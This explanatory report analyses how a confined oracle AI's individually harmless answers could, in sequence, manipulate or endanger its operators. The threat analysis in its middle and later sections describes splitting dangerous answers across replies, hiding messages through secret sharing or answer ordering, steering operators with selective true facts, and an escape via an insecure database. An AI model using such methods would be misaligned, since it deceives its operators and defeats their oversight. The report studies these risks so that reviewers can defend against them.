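# How a series of individually harmless answers from an oracle AI can manipulate or endanger its operators

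## What is an oracle AI, and how would its answers be checked?

An oracle AI is a system that is permitted to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It operates no machinery and sends no unprompted messages. Researchers took up the idea as a way for people to use a machine much more capable than themselves without giving it the means to act. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard treatment is a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

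The operator is the person who asks the oracle questions and acts on its answers. A reviewer, who may be a person or a program, decides whether an answer may be released and whether anyone may use it. The record stores the questions, answers, refusals and the decisions people made on them. Single-answer review means judging each answer by itself, and sequence review means judging the whole record together. Every answer in a series can pass single-answer review, and the series can still mislead the operator or give them something dangerous.

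### Why people proposed oracles

Part of the appeal of an oracle AI is that it has few physical means of escape. A machine with access to a factory could free itself in many ways, but nearly all of them are unavailable to a machine that can only exchange text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to the 2012 article, counts this as a definite gain, even though the machine can still try to persuade people.

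The same paper argues that if libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each built an autonomous AI they regarded as safe, the machines would differ, because each group would have to give its machine most of its own values. If the same groups set out to build a safe oracle, they would all aim for a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper roughly measures this difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A group's values take much more description than "stay put and answer truthfully", so a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to build, though the paper cautions against taking this estimate too literally.

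This argument has a weakness, because most interesting questions have many true answers and requiring accuracy doesn't determine which of them to give. A libertarian and a communist could agree that a forecast of tax revenue should be accurate but disagree about which of the tax's consequences to mention. Some disagreement about values therefore remains in the choice of what to say.

Confinement also doesn't stop an oracle from persuading its operators. The companion paper reports role-playing trials in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He succeeded in three of five trials, even though the gatekeepers would receive ten dollars for refusing. Five informal trials are too few to show how often this would happen, but they make it hard to claim that a channel is harmless because it carries only text.

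### The scheme of 2012

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom start with a confined machine that can communicate only through text. Its operators ask narrow questions and avoid long, undirected conversations, which would give a persuasive system the most opportunity to manipulate them. A prediction question asks what will happen, or what would happen if someone took a certain action, while a problem-solving question asks how to bring something about. Operators can eventually check a forecast against events, but a reviewer has to understand why a plan or design works before anyone carries it out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that brilliant technology could contain undetectable "poison pills".

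Some further precautions, used in addition to the box, limit what the machine can do or say. Engineers might reset it after each run, or restrict its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" (later work calls this design a low-bandwidth oracle). Shorter answers are individually safer, but they contain less information, so the operator needs to ask more follow-up questions and the series grows longer. According to the companion paper, short answers also do not stop the machine from manipulating people through the content of its answers.

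Other precautions try to shape the machine's motivation or to catch bad behaviour early. One of the better ideas for early detection is a random test. Operators ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. Once they have the answers, they pick, say, a thousand at random and check them exhaustively. Because they choose afterwards, the machine cannot behave well only on the tested questions. The test would give a decent estimate of how often the answers are true, but an oracle that never gave a false answer would get a perfect score even if its true answers, taken together, manipulated or endangered the operators.

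Today's chatbots roughly approximate an oracle AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed systems, notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, such as by deploying malicious code they wrote, while AI agents can cause harm directly. The index includes only systems that have write access to a computer and can choose their own tools. It distinguishes chat with web search from browser agents because such chat mainly retrieves and summarises information, though a search request is arguably already an effect on the world beyond giving an answer. "Oracle" therefore describes how a model is deployed more than the model itself. The same language models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

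### One question through the procedure

Suppose a regional health office uses an oracle to plan for the winter. The operator asks how many influenza patients the region's hospitals will admit in January. The oracle answers 4,200, give or take a few hundred. The reviewer compares this with past winters, looks for anything dangerous in the text, finds nothing and releases the answer. The operator decides to move 200 beds from surgery to the medical wards, and the decision goes into the record beside the answer. A week later she asks how the hospitals could shorten an influenza patient's stay, and the procedure starts again.

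The review step can take a more exact form. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is. A layer of auditable code stands between the predictor and the user. The code can release an estimate, withhold it, or first run it past a guardrail, for which the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the answer goes out and if it does not. The comparison is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Writing H for the harm, the system withholds the answer when

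log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) > α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

If a reviewer applies a rule of this kind to one answer at a time, a series of answers can pass and still greatly increase the probability of harm, even if every estimate is correct. Suppose α is 0.1 and the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 before the oracle answers anything. An answer passes if it raises the odds of harm by no more than about a tenth. If thirty answers pass, each just under the threshold and each measured against the situation that the earlier ones have created, together they can multiply the odds by about twenty, which brings the probability of harm to roughly 1 in 50.

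Bengio and colleagues base their safety proof on a limit on harm for the system as a whole, rather than relying on the threshold for a single answer. Their main argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, which their training method never rewards. That argument covers hidden aims inside the predictor but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also makes clear. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the proposal, hopes to use the predictor to screen other AI systems by looking at their responses and history, which would be a kind of sequence review.

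In the health office example, the first answer affects almost every part of the second round. The operator would have asked about something else if the forecast had been low. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is called adaptive questioning, and it is how any sensible person uses an adviser. The oracle may also remember the earlier exchange. Even if engineers wipe its memory, the wording of a new question can reveal what happened before. For example, a question that mentions 200 extra beds reveals what the operator did with the forecast. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a capable system could deduce huge amounts from any question, and that people could not tell how much they had given away.

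The old answer influenced the reviewer's expectations for the winter, which the reviewer now uses to judge the new answer. If the old answer turned out right, the reviewer may well check the new one less carefully. The hospitals also have free beds, so doctors may admit patients they would otherwise have sent home, which raises admissions towards the forecast. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, notes that this problem can arise even if an oracle only predicts as accurately as it can. A reviewer who reads only the text about hospital stays cannot take these effects into account.

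### What the threat model assumes

We can start by assuming that the oracle is perfectly confined, with no hidden channel to the outside and no connection to other systems. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the same assumption to isolate the remaining problem, which is that "the AI can affect the world through its answers."

This report also assumes that a competent reviewer checks each answer on its own and approves it. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the worst case as an oracle with a list of possible outputs, at least one of which would eventually lead to its release. At best, single-answer review blocks every output that is dangerous on its own, but the outputs it permits could still be dangerous in combination.

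It is an open question whether the oracle has aims of its own. According to LessWrong's summary, Yudkowsky argued informally that every oracle will be driven by goals. Very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so an intelligent system must have a process for selecting them, whose goal is correct belief. More computing power would serve that goal, so the oracle might come to seek resources outside its box. This last step is doubtful, because a process can select among beliefs without selecting among actions by their consequences. Bengio and colleagues are trying to build a predictor that works this way. The threat model doesn't need to settle the dispute. An oracle with aims might search for a harmful series of answers, but the harm could also come from accident or the operator's own intentions, even if the oracle has no aims.

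The remaining assumption is that operators act on what they read. An oracle whose answers nobody acted on would be harmless but useless. There is some evidence that people rely on such answers more than they realise. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses "oracle" as a metaphor for a chatbot that people treat as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. The study found that this use rose between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public collections. It found a similar trend in 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own histories, and these people tended to underestimate how much they used chatbots this way. Trained operators working with a reviewer might be warier than members of the public seeking personal advice. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites early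 evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A good record of past answers would do little to weaken that tendency.

### Steering and assembly

One of two harms that can follow is steering, which means moving an operator's beliefs or decisions towards an outcome through the choice, order or wording of answers. News feeds are an everyday example. Armstrong and O'Rourke call news aggregation programs very weak manipulative oracles, since they deliver stories that reinforce what the user already thinks. Each story may be accurate, and an editor who checked them one by one would have no reason to remove any. After a year, the reader is more certain of his opinions than the news as a whole would justify, quite possibly without anyone having intended it.

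Assembly means building a dangerous plan or piece of knowledge from parts that arrive in separate answers. A burglar could ask one neighbour when a family goes on holiday, another where they leave the spare key and a third whether the alarm still works. Each reply is harmless on its own, but together they are enough to plan a break-in. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs from language models by breaking a request into smaller steps. In both cases the person asking means harm, but an innocent operator could also assemble something dangerous, for example by building a device from components that a reviewer approved on different days, without anyone having considered what they do once connected.

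A reviewer can check for assembly by reading the answers together to see whether they amount to a plan, which takes expertise but little information beyond the record. Steering is harder to find in the record. The health office's record contains a forecast of influenza admissions and a list of ways to shorten hospital stays, all of it correct. It doesn't mention the patients whose operations the office postponed, because the operator never asked about them and the oracle never brought them up.

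## How can answers that are safe one by one be dangerous together?

A low-bandwidth oracle chooses every answer from a fixed list of messages that its designers have already approved. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this list L. It contains no dangerous answers, so the oracle can't send one. The smallest useful list contains only "yes" and "no". To build a longer one, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that might get the oracle released, and permit only shorter messages.

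This guarantee covers a single answer. An operator who asks two questions receives a pair of messages, and the possible pairs form a much larger set, L × L. The designers approved each message in L but did not check the pairs, and two messages that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

### A ten-bit answer in two halves

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the designers trust messages of up to five bits (0s or 1s). There are 2⁵ = 32 five-bit messages. The operator has a question with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. She might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, then join the halves. The halves can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, so together the oracles can send any ten-bit message, and the five-bit limit no longer excludes any of them.

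Suppose the question is which of 1,024 valve designs to install in a chemical plant, and only design 677 would fail under pressure. In binary, 677 is 1010100101, so to recommend it, one oracle answers 10101 and the other answers 00101. A reviewer who sees only one of these halves can narrow the answer to 32 designs, 31 of them sound. Rejecting either half would block design 677 but also rule out 31 sound designs, and the reviewer has no reason to reject the half they see.

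Ten bits are too few for an argument or a threat, so the danger here comes from the design they identify. A message persuading its reader to release an oracle would presumably have to be much longer, but it could arrive in pieces in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry most about cases where the operators can judge only the complete answer, because two oracles could then each supply part of a dangerous message and both gain when someone reads it. If the operators can verify the first half before asking for the second, this opportunity disappears. A single oracle that collects reward over many questions has much the same opportunity, which is why they insist on episodic reward, which depends only on the current answer.

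Approving every possible series in advance is impractical, because 20 answers of five bits each can form 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, more than 10³⁰. In the worst case, testing a sample of them can't rule out danger either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an AI agent whose memory holds n entries, each with k possible values, and a tester who can only watch how it responds. It proves that a tester who is never wrong needs at least kⁿ + n − 1 observations. The proof uses an agent that goes through every possible memory state. If the tester skips even one, they can't distinguish a safe agent from one that makes a dangerous request only in that state. Real systems are more regular, so testing is still worth doing, but it can't guarantee that no sequence of answers ends badly.

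### Harm that needs every part

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces the problem to three items, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. Someone who has only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but if two such people pool u₁ and u₂, they can obtain f. This could never happen if every rule needed just one input, because one of them could already obtain alone anything they could obtain together.

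Spera proves this for AI agents that combine their capabilities, but the items could equally be pieces of knowledge from separate answers. Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is old. Computer security researchers, for instance, have studied for decades how an intruder can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one.

The burglar who collected a family's holiday dates, the location of their spare key and the state of their alarm needed all three. Spera calls such a collection a minimal unsafe set, one that is unsafe but becomes safe if any item is removed. Because any two of the burglar's facts are harmless together, a reviewer who compared every pair of answers would miss the danger.

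With a full list of minimal unsafe sets, a reviewer could check the record against the list after every answer. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is intractable in general, but this looks mistaken, because the paper's own fast algorithm can decide it by running on the whole set and then again with each item removed in turn. The main obstacle is that the reviewer has to know every rule by which pieces of knowledge combine, and nobody has such rules for chemistry or computer security, let alone for everything an oracle might discuss. The list could also be enormous.

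Steps that need several inputs at once seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems working with several tools and found such a step in 42.6% of them. The figure depends partly on how Spera labelled the steps, and the tasks were ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence of how often harmful plans have this structure.

### Two parts that each reveal nothing

In the valve example, each half still gives the reviewer some information, because it narrows 1,024 designs to 32. A technique from cryptography called secret sharing removes even that. To split a four-bit message m into two parts, draw a four-bit string r at random, with all 16 strings equally likely. This is the first part. The second part, s, is the exclusive-or of r and m, written r ⊕ m. Exclusive-or compares two strings position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example:

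r = 0110

m = 1011

s = r ⊕ m = 1101

Anyone who holds both parts can recover the message by applying exclusive-or again, since 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011.

The first part reveals nothing about m because chance alone produced it. The second part depends on m, but it reveals nothing either. Suppose a reviewer sees s = 1101. Every possible message could have led to it, each through a different r:

| If the message m is | then r must have been |
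|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0001 | 1100 |
| 1011 | 0110 |
| 1111 | 0010 |

The other twelve messages work the same way. For each m there is exactly one suitable r, namely s ⊕ m, and its probability is 1/16. Therefore

P(s = 1101 | m) = 1/16 for every m,

and the same holds for every other value of s. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who sees one part should give each message exactly the probability it had before. If 1011 stands for a dangerous procedure, then no reviewer can find it by examining either answer alone, however intelligent the reviewer is, because neither answer contains any information about it.

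A reviewer could still decide in advance which first parts and which second parts to allow, so that no allowed pair combines to 1011. Of the 256 possible pairs, 16 combine to 1011, one for each first part. Each allowed first part therefore rules out a different second part. If the reviewer allows n first parts, at most 16 − n second parts remain, which leaves at most n(16 − n) pairs. This number is largest when n = 8, at 64 pairs. Blocking the 16 dangerous pairs this way also blocks at least 176 harmless ones.

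The technique also works with more parts. With two random strings r₁ and r₂, the three parts r₁, r₂ and r₁ ⊕ r₂ ⊕ m reveal the message m when combined, but any two of them look random. A reviewer who compared each answer only with the previous one would not detect the message.

### When leakage adds up

It may seem odd that two answers can reveal everything when each reveals nothing, because information often does add up in an orderly way. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, work out when it does. They measure how much an observation Y helps someone guess a secret X, or anything that depends on X. Their measure, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which Y can multiply the chance of a correct guess. A leak of one bit can at most double that chance, and a leak of ℓ bits can multiply it by at most 2^ℓ. When X and Y each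 have finitely many possible values, the formula is

Leak(X → Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

That is, for each possible observation y, take the highest probability that any secret x gives it, and add these up.

In the four-bit example, the second part, s, has 16 possible values, and the highest probability of each across all messages is 1/16. These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so s leaks nothing. By the same calculation, r leaks nothing either. The two parts together have 256 possible pairs of values. Each pair is compatible with only one message, which produces it with probability 1/16, so the sum is 256/16 = 16 and the leak is four bits. Someone who sees both parts goes from a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the message to knowing it.

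Issa and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the two observations, Y and Z, are independent given the secret. In that case

Leak(X → (Y, Z)) ≤ Leak(X → Y) + Leak(X → Z).

The condition means that someone who already knew the secret could learn nothing about one observation from the other. If it holds throughout a series, reviewing each answer separately can guarantee a limit on the total leak. Twenty answers that leak a tenth of a bit each leak at most two bits in total, so they can raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the secret to at most 4 in 1,000. Secret sharing breaks the condition, because s is made using r, so someone who knows the message and sees r can calculate s exactly. An oracle can also break it by choosing a later answer based on an earlier one.

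A weaker inequality holds even for coordinated answers:

Leak(X → (Y, Z)) ≤ Leak(X → Z) + Leak(X → Y | Z).

The last term is how much Y leaks to someone who already has Z. In the example it is four bits, so the sum gives the correct total of 0 + 4 = 4 bits. A reviewer can rely on this inequality only by scoring each answer against the record, which is already a form of sequence review.

The burglar's three facts differ from the two random-looking strings. A neighbour who truthfully reports where the key is adds no coordination between the replies, because the facts about the house determine all of them. The leaks therefore add up normally, but the harm jumps when the burglar learns the third fact. A limit on total leakage could catch him before then, but only if the reviewer knew which facts to protect. Issa and colleagues developed their measure for problems where the designer knows what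 is sensitive, such as keystroke timing that can give away a password. Someone reviewing an oracle's answers may not know that a dangerous procedure exists, so there may be no secret to put into the formula.

### Spelling out a plan in yes and no

An informal argument applies this reasoning to an oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no". Suppose the oracle has some aim, answers correctly until its operators trust it, and then works out a procedure that would achieve the aim if people followed it. A procedure is a finite set of instructions, so a finite string of 0s and 1s can encode it. The oracle could convey this string by answering questions such as "is the first bit 1?", "is the second bit 1?", and so on. Each answer is a single word, but together the answers contain the entire procedure. The operators might act on it gradually without seeing what it would achieve.

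A 300-word plan has about 1,800 characters. At eight bits per character, sending it would take 14,400 yes/no answers or 2,880 five-bit answers. Compression would reduce these numbers considerably. Short answers therefore slow the transfer but don't limit the total unless someone also limits the number of questions.

No ordinary operator would ask whether the first bit is 1, let alone ask thousands of such questions. A malicious operator might, to extract a harmful program piece by piece, but a reviewer could easily spot the questions. The argument also assumes a motive without explaining where it comes from. A more serious problem is that ordinary factual questions leave the oracle nothing to choose. If the operator of the regional health office asks whether a hospital has more than 500 beds, the facts determine the answer, and an oracle that needed a different answer for its hidden string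 would have to lie. As long as the oracle is truthful and has no influence over the questions, the operator and the facts determine the sequence of answers.

### Free choices among correct answers

Most useful questions leave the oracle more choice in how it answers. When the health office asks how hospitals could shorten an influenza patient's stay, the oracle might list five measures that are equally worth trying. It can put them in any of 120 orders, all equally correct. Choosing one order takes almost seven bits, more than the five that the designers in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example were willing to trust. The oracle also chooses which five measures to include and how to word them.

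The reply to the objection therefore holds, though the oracle's free choices matter in two different ways. The order of a list could carry a hidden message, but only to a reader who knows how to decode it. A free choice can also cause harm without any decoding if operators build what the oracle recommends.

*How to safely use an optimizer*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, proposes a way to limit this freedom. It assumes that an untrusted oracle can find many acceptable answers to a question, and that only a tiny share of them serve some hidden purpose. The operators accept only answers from a random subset of all possible answers. They can do this with little computation by using a random hash function, which assigns each answer a number, and accepting only answers with a particular number.

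Suppose a question has a million acceptable answers, ten of which are dangerous, and the random rule keeps one answer in 10,000. About a hundred acceptable answers survive, and the chance that the oracle can still pick a dangerous one is at most 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

In the comments, a critic argued that dangerous answers needn't be rare. He imagined operators asking for a plan to cure cancer that has to name a database program. Two reputable programs would work equally well, but people often leave one of them open to strangers by not changing its default password. An oracle that always picked that program would be using only a single binary choice, and each plan would look reasonable. Another commenter objected that the critic had let the oracle control exactly the choice that mattered. If the random rule left two acceptable plans, the oracle could choose only between those two, and both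 might name the same database program.

That objection is correct, but it only partly saves the method. If half of all acceptable plans specify the risky database, an oracle that can choose between two random survivors can raise the chance of the risky choice from 50% to 75%. Suppose that harm requires the risky choice in each of four separate answers. By chance this would happen one time in 16, or about 6%. An oracle that can choose between two random survivors each time succeeds with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, while an oracle with no restriction succeeds every time.

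The random rule helps against plans assembled from several answers, but much less than against a single dangerous answer. It depends on dangerous answers being rare, and the parts of an assembled plan can be common answers. The operators could tighten the rule until only about one acceptable answer survives, which would leave the oracle almost no choice, but some questions would then have no acceptable answer left. The post warns against relaxing the rule whenever the oracle claims to have found nothing, since an oracle might withhold answers to get the rule relaxed.

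### Who puts the parts together

Spera's rule produces f as soon as u₁ and u₂ are both present. With answers in a record, someone has to combine them, and a physical plan also requires materials, money, skill and time. These requirements make some of the theoretical dangers much less likely in practice. For example, two strings that yield a message under exclusive-or are harmless to an operator who has no reason to combine them. Secret sharing therefore proves that reviewing answers one at a time can fail, but it doesn't show that an unsuspecting operator would ever be at risk from that failure.

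In the ten-bit example, the operators split the question themselves, so they naturally join the halves and then install the valve. The burglar also combines his facts deliberately. To use an innocent operator, an oracle would need to supply parts that she would put together in the normal course of her job, such as components of one machine or settings on one computer network.

The critic of the random rule described how this might happen even if the oracle wasn't plotting anything. In his example, the operators request the cancer plan dozens of times, read every version closely and find no step that would copy the oracle to the outside world. They then run the plan on rented computers without changing the database's default password. Within hours, strangers find the database and copy the oracle from its backups. The post's author replied that the operators could easily have prevented this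 by keeping the oracle's own machine off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different one. That would have protected the oracle but left the database open. No answer mentioned a password, so reviewers had no dangerous step to find, and the operators created the danger when they switched the system on with the default password in place.

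## How can true answers steer the person who asks?

Correct answers can change what an operator believes and decides, even when they can't be assembled into a dangerous plan. An oracle that gives only true answers still selects which facts to include and how precisely to report them. It may also set the order in which people consider their options, and it can leave questions unanswered.

### Twenty true answers that favour one conclusion

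Suppose the operator at the regional health office thinks there is a 5% chance that the hospitals' oxygen supplier will fail to deliver this winter. Over several weeks she asks the oracle about the supplier. Every answer is true, but the oracle always picks a fact that is evidence the supplier will fail, such as a change of accountants or a lorry that failed an inspection. Each fact is weak evidence, only 1.2 times as likely to be true if the supplier is going to fail as if it isn't. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio.

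By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.2. The odds start at 5 to 95, so after n answers they are

(5/95) × 1.2ⁿ.

| Answers | Probability that the supplier will fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 17 | 54% |
| 20 | 67% |

The seventeenth answer moves the operator past 50%, which might be the point where she cancels the contract. No single answer moves her by as much as five percentage points, so a reviewer looking for answers with a large effect would find none.

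The calculation assumes that the facts are independent evidence about the supplier, but real facts often share a cause. A cut in the maintenance budget could explain both the failed inspection and a string of late deliveries. If the twenty facts came from only four causes, and the facts from each cause repeated the same evidence, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, and the operator's estimate should stop at about 10%.

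People who overlook this treat each part of a joint signal as if it were separate evidence, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gives a language model the role of a listener who makes this mistake. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) reports a proof by Levy and colleagues that a persuader can bring such a listener to any beliefs the persuader wants.

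The calculation also assumes that the operator makes no allowance for how the oracle chose its facts. A suspicious operator would ask how likely the oracle was to find twenty favourable facts in any case. Suppose that any given fact about the supplier favours the claim with probability 6/11 if the supplier will fail and 5/11 if it won't, which produces the ratio of 1.2. The right conclusion then depends on how many facts the oracle had to choose from:

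- If there were only twenty facts and all of them favoured the claim, 67% is correct.
- If there were forty, the oracle could find twenty favourable ones about 77% of the time if the supplier will fail and about 34% of the time if it won't. The ratio is 2.3, and the operator should believe the claim at about 11%.
- If there were two hundred, the oracle could almost certainly find twenty either way. The answers tell her nothing, and she should stay at 5%.

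To make this correction, the operator has to know roughly how many facts the oracle chose from and what rule it used. She usually knows neither. She could ask for the evidence against the claim, but the oracle would choose that evidence too. If she discounts everything the oracle says, its selection can't mislead her, but she will also ignore an honest warning. A long run of answers that all favour the same side does give her one clue, because it would be surprising if nobody had selected them.

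### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

An adviser can sometimes steer people even when they know its motives and methods. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3.

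The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law obliges him to report the full result. His best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. In 100 such cases, the results would on average be:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
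| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time. In the model, the judge convicts when the chances are even. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could choose a test that incriminated slightly fewer innocent people.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. She would convict nobody with no investigation and 30% with a perfect one.

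The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to where they started, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Within that limit, the prosecutor can spread her beliefs however he likes. He gains nothing from making her more than 50% sure of guilt, so he makes her exactly that sure as often as possible. A result that points to innocence doesn't hurt his case, because she would have acquitted anyway.

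The judge is also no worse off than if the prosecutor had investigated nothing. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With his investigation, she is still right in 70, since she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time, but the prosecutor designed one that gets him 60 convictions without making her right more often.

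An oracle could do the same by choosing how much detail to report. Suppose the health office asks it to label suppliers "high risk" or "low risk", and the operator drops any supplier that is at least 50% likely to fail. If 30% of suppliers will fail, the oracle could label all of those high risk, along with three-sevenths of the sound ones. Half the suppliers in the high-risk group would then fail. The operator could know how the oracle assigned the labels and still drop twice as many suppliers as she would if she knew which ones would fail.

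The judge also sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor can't suppress the result. An operator rarely has either protection. An oracle could run several analyses and mention only the one with a convenient result, which brings back the problem of selection. The model also needs an agreed list of the possible states of the world. In the LessWrong discussion *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist connects the model with persuasive AI, and one objection raised there is that drawing up such a list is practically impossible in most cases. The example proves that a rational listener can be steered, but it doesn't estimate how much an oracle could gain by doing so.

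### Well-calibrated forecasts can still steer

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Operators can check an oracle's calibration from its record without understanding how the oracle works, but the prosecutor's investigation would pass this test. A predictor that gave sixty defendants a 50% chance of guilt and the other forty a 0% chance would be perfectly calibrated.

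*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a predictor whose owner and users want different things. The users take every forecast at face value. If the forecasts have to be perfectly calibrated, the owner's problem is the same as in Bayesian persuasion. If users tolerate some error, the owner can do better. Suppose the tolerated error in the courtroom example is five percentage points on average. The predictor could then announce 50% for seventy defendants, of whom only thirty, or 43%, are guilty. Convictions would rise from 60% to 70%.

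Feng and Tang also derive the best predictor for an owner whose payoff depends only on what the forecasts lead users to do. It overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between. Machine learning researchers have found similar errors in ordinary neural networks, so this pattern in the record would not prove that anyone intended to steer users.

### What a series adds

Spreading information over time doesn't change how it affects the beliefs of a listener who follows Bayes' rule exactly. Azrieli and Das explain that a single signal can produce the same beliefs, with the same probabilities, as any sequence of signals. The oracle could have put all twenty facts about the oxygen supplier into one long answer. For such an operator, the risk in a series is that a reviewer who sees only one answer at a time never judges the whole case.

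Most people don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Azrieli and Das consider listeners who move only part of the way towards the belief that the evidence supports, a habit that experiments have often found. Suppose the judge moves only a fifth of the way. If she sees conclusive proof of guilt, her belief rises from 0.3 to

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44,

and she acquits. No single piece of evidence could make her convict. But a second conclusive piece raises her belief to

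0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.552,

and she convicts. In this model the second piece can simply repeat the first.

Here, repeated investigations bring a stubborn judge closer to the truth, but the prosecutor can also exploit them. She never rules guilt out completely, so if one investigation points to innocence, he can begin another. Azrieli and Das prove that in several standard settings persuaders gain from using a sequence, including some settings where they could gain nothing from a fully rational listener. There is a limit to how far even a very long sequence can move a stubborn listener, but no such limit protects a listener who neglects correlation.

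### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

Steering doesn't have to change anyone's beliefs. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority vote whether to change the hospitals' winter plan. The current plan is x, and y is the same plan with a more expensive supplier and no advantages. Two other plans, a and b, are quite different. The reviewers rank the four plans as follows, best first:

- Reviewer 1: x, y, b, a
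- Reviewer 2: a, x, y, b
- Reviewer 3: b, a, x, y

A group asks the oracle for a possible alternative to the current plan, votes on it, and then asks again. The oracle proposes plan a, then plan b, then plan y.

| Proposed change | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to a | against | for | for | passes 2 to 1 |
| a to b | for | against | for | passes 2 to 1 |
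| b to y | for | for | against | passes 2 to 1 |

The hospitals end up with y, although all three reviewers prefer x. The oracle described every plan accurately, and each reviewer voted according to their own ranking. Someone checking the oracle's answers would find that a majority had supported each proposal.

*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives the same pattern of preferences with different letters. A fourth vote, on changing y back to x, would pass unanimously and complete the cycle of majorities, so the oracle gets its result by stopping before that vote.

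Such cycles are easy to find when options differ in more than one respect, such as cost and speed. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore reach practically any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than an available alternative.

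*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why this is harder in practice. The person who sets the agenda has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to vote sincerely and notice even tiny differences between options. The paper places the options on a map, where each voter prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal point. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line, called the yolk, marks the centre of opinion. Moving the group towards this centre is easy, but if the yolk is small, moving the group far away from it takes an agenda that is impractically long or jumps back and forth across the map.

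Changing the procedure can also help. Feld and colleagues note that British and American legislatures normally include the existing policy in the final vote. If the reviewers had to compare the last surviving plan, y, with x, they would reject y by three votes to none. Voters who can look ahead may also protect themselves. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, finds that strategic voters who eliminate options one after another never end up with an option that everyone likes less than another. But looking ahead requires knowing the agenda, and the three reviewers don't know what the oracle will propose next.

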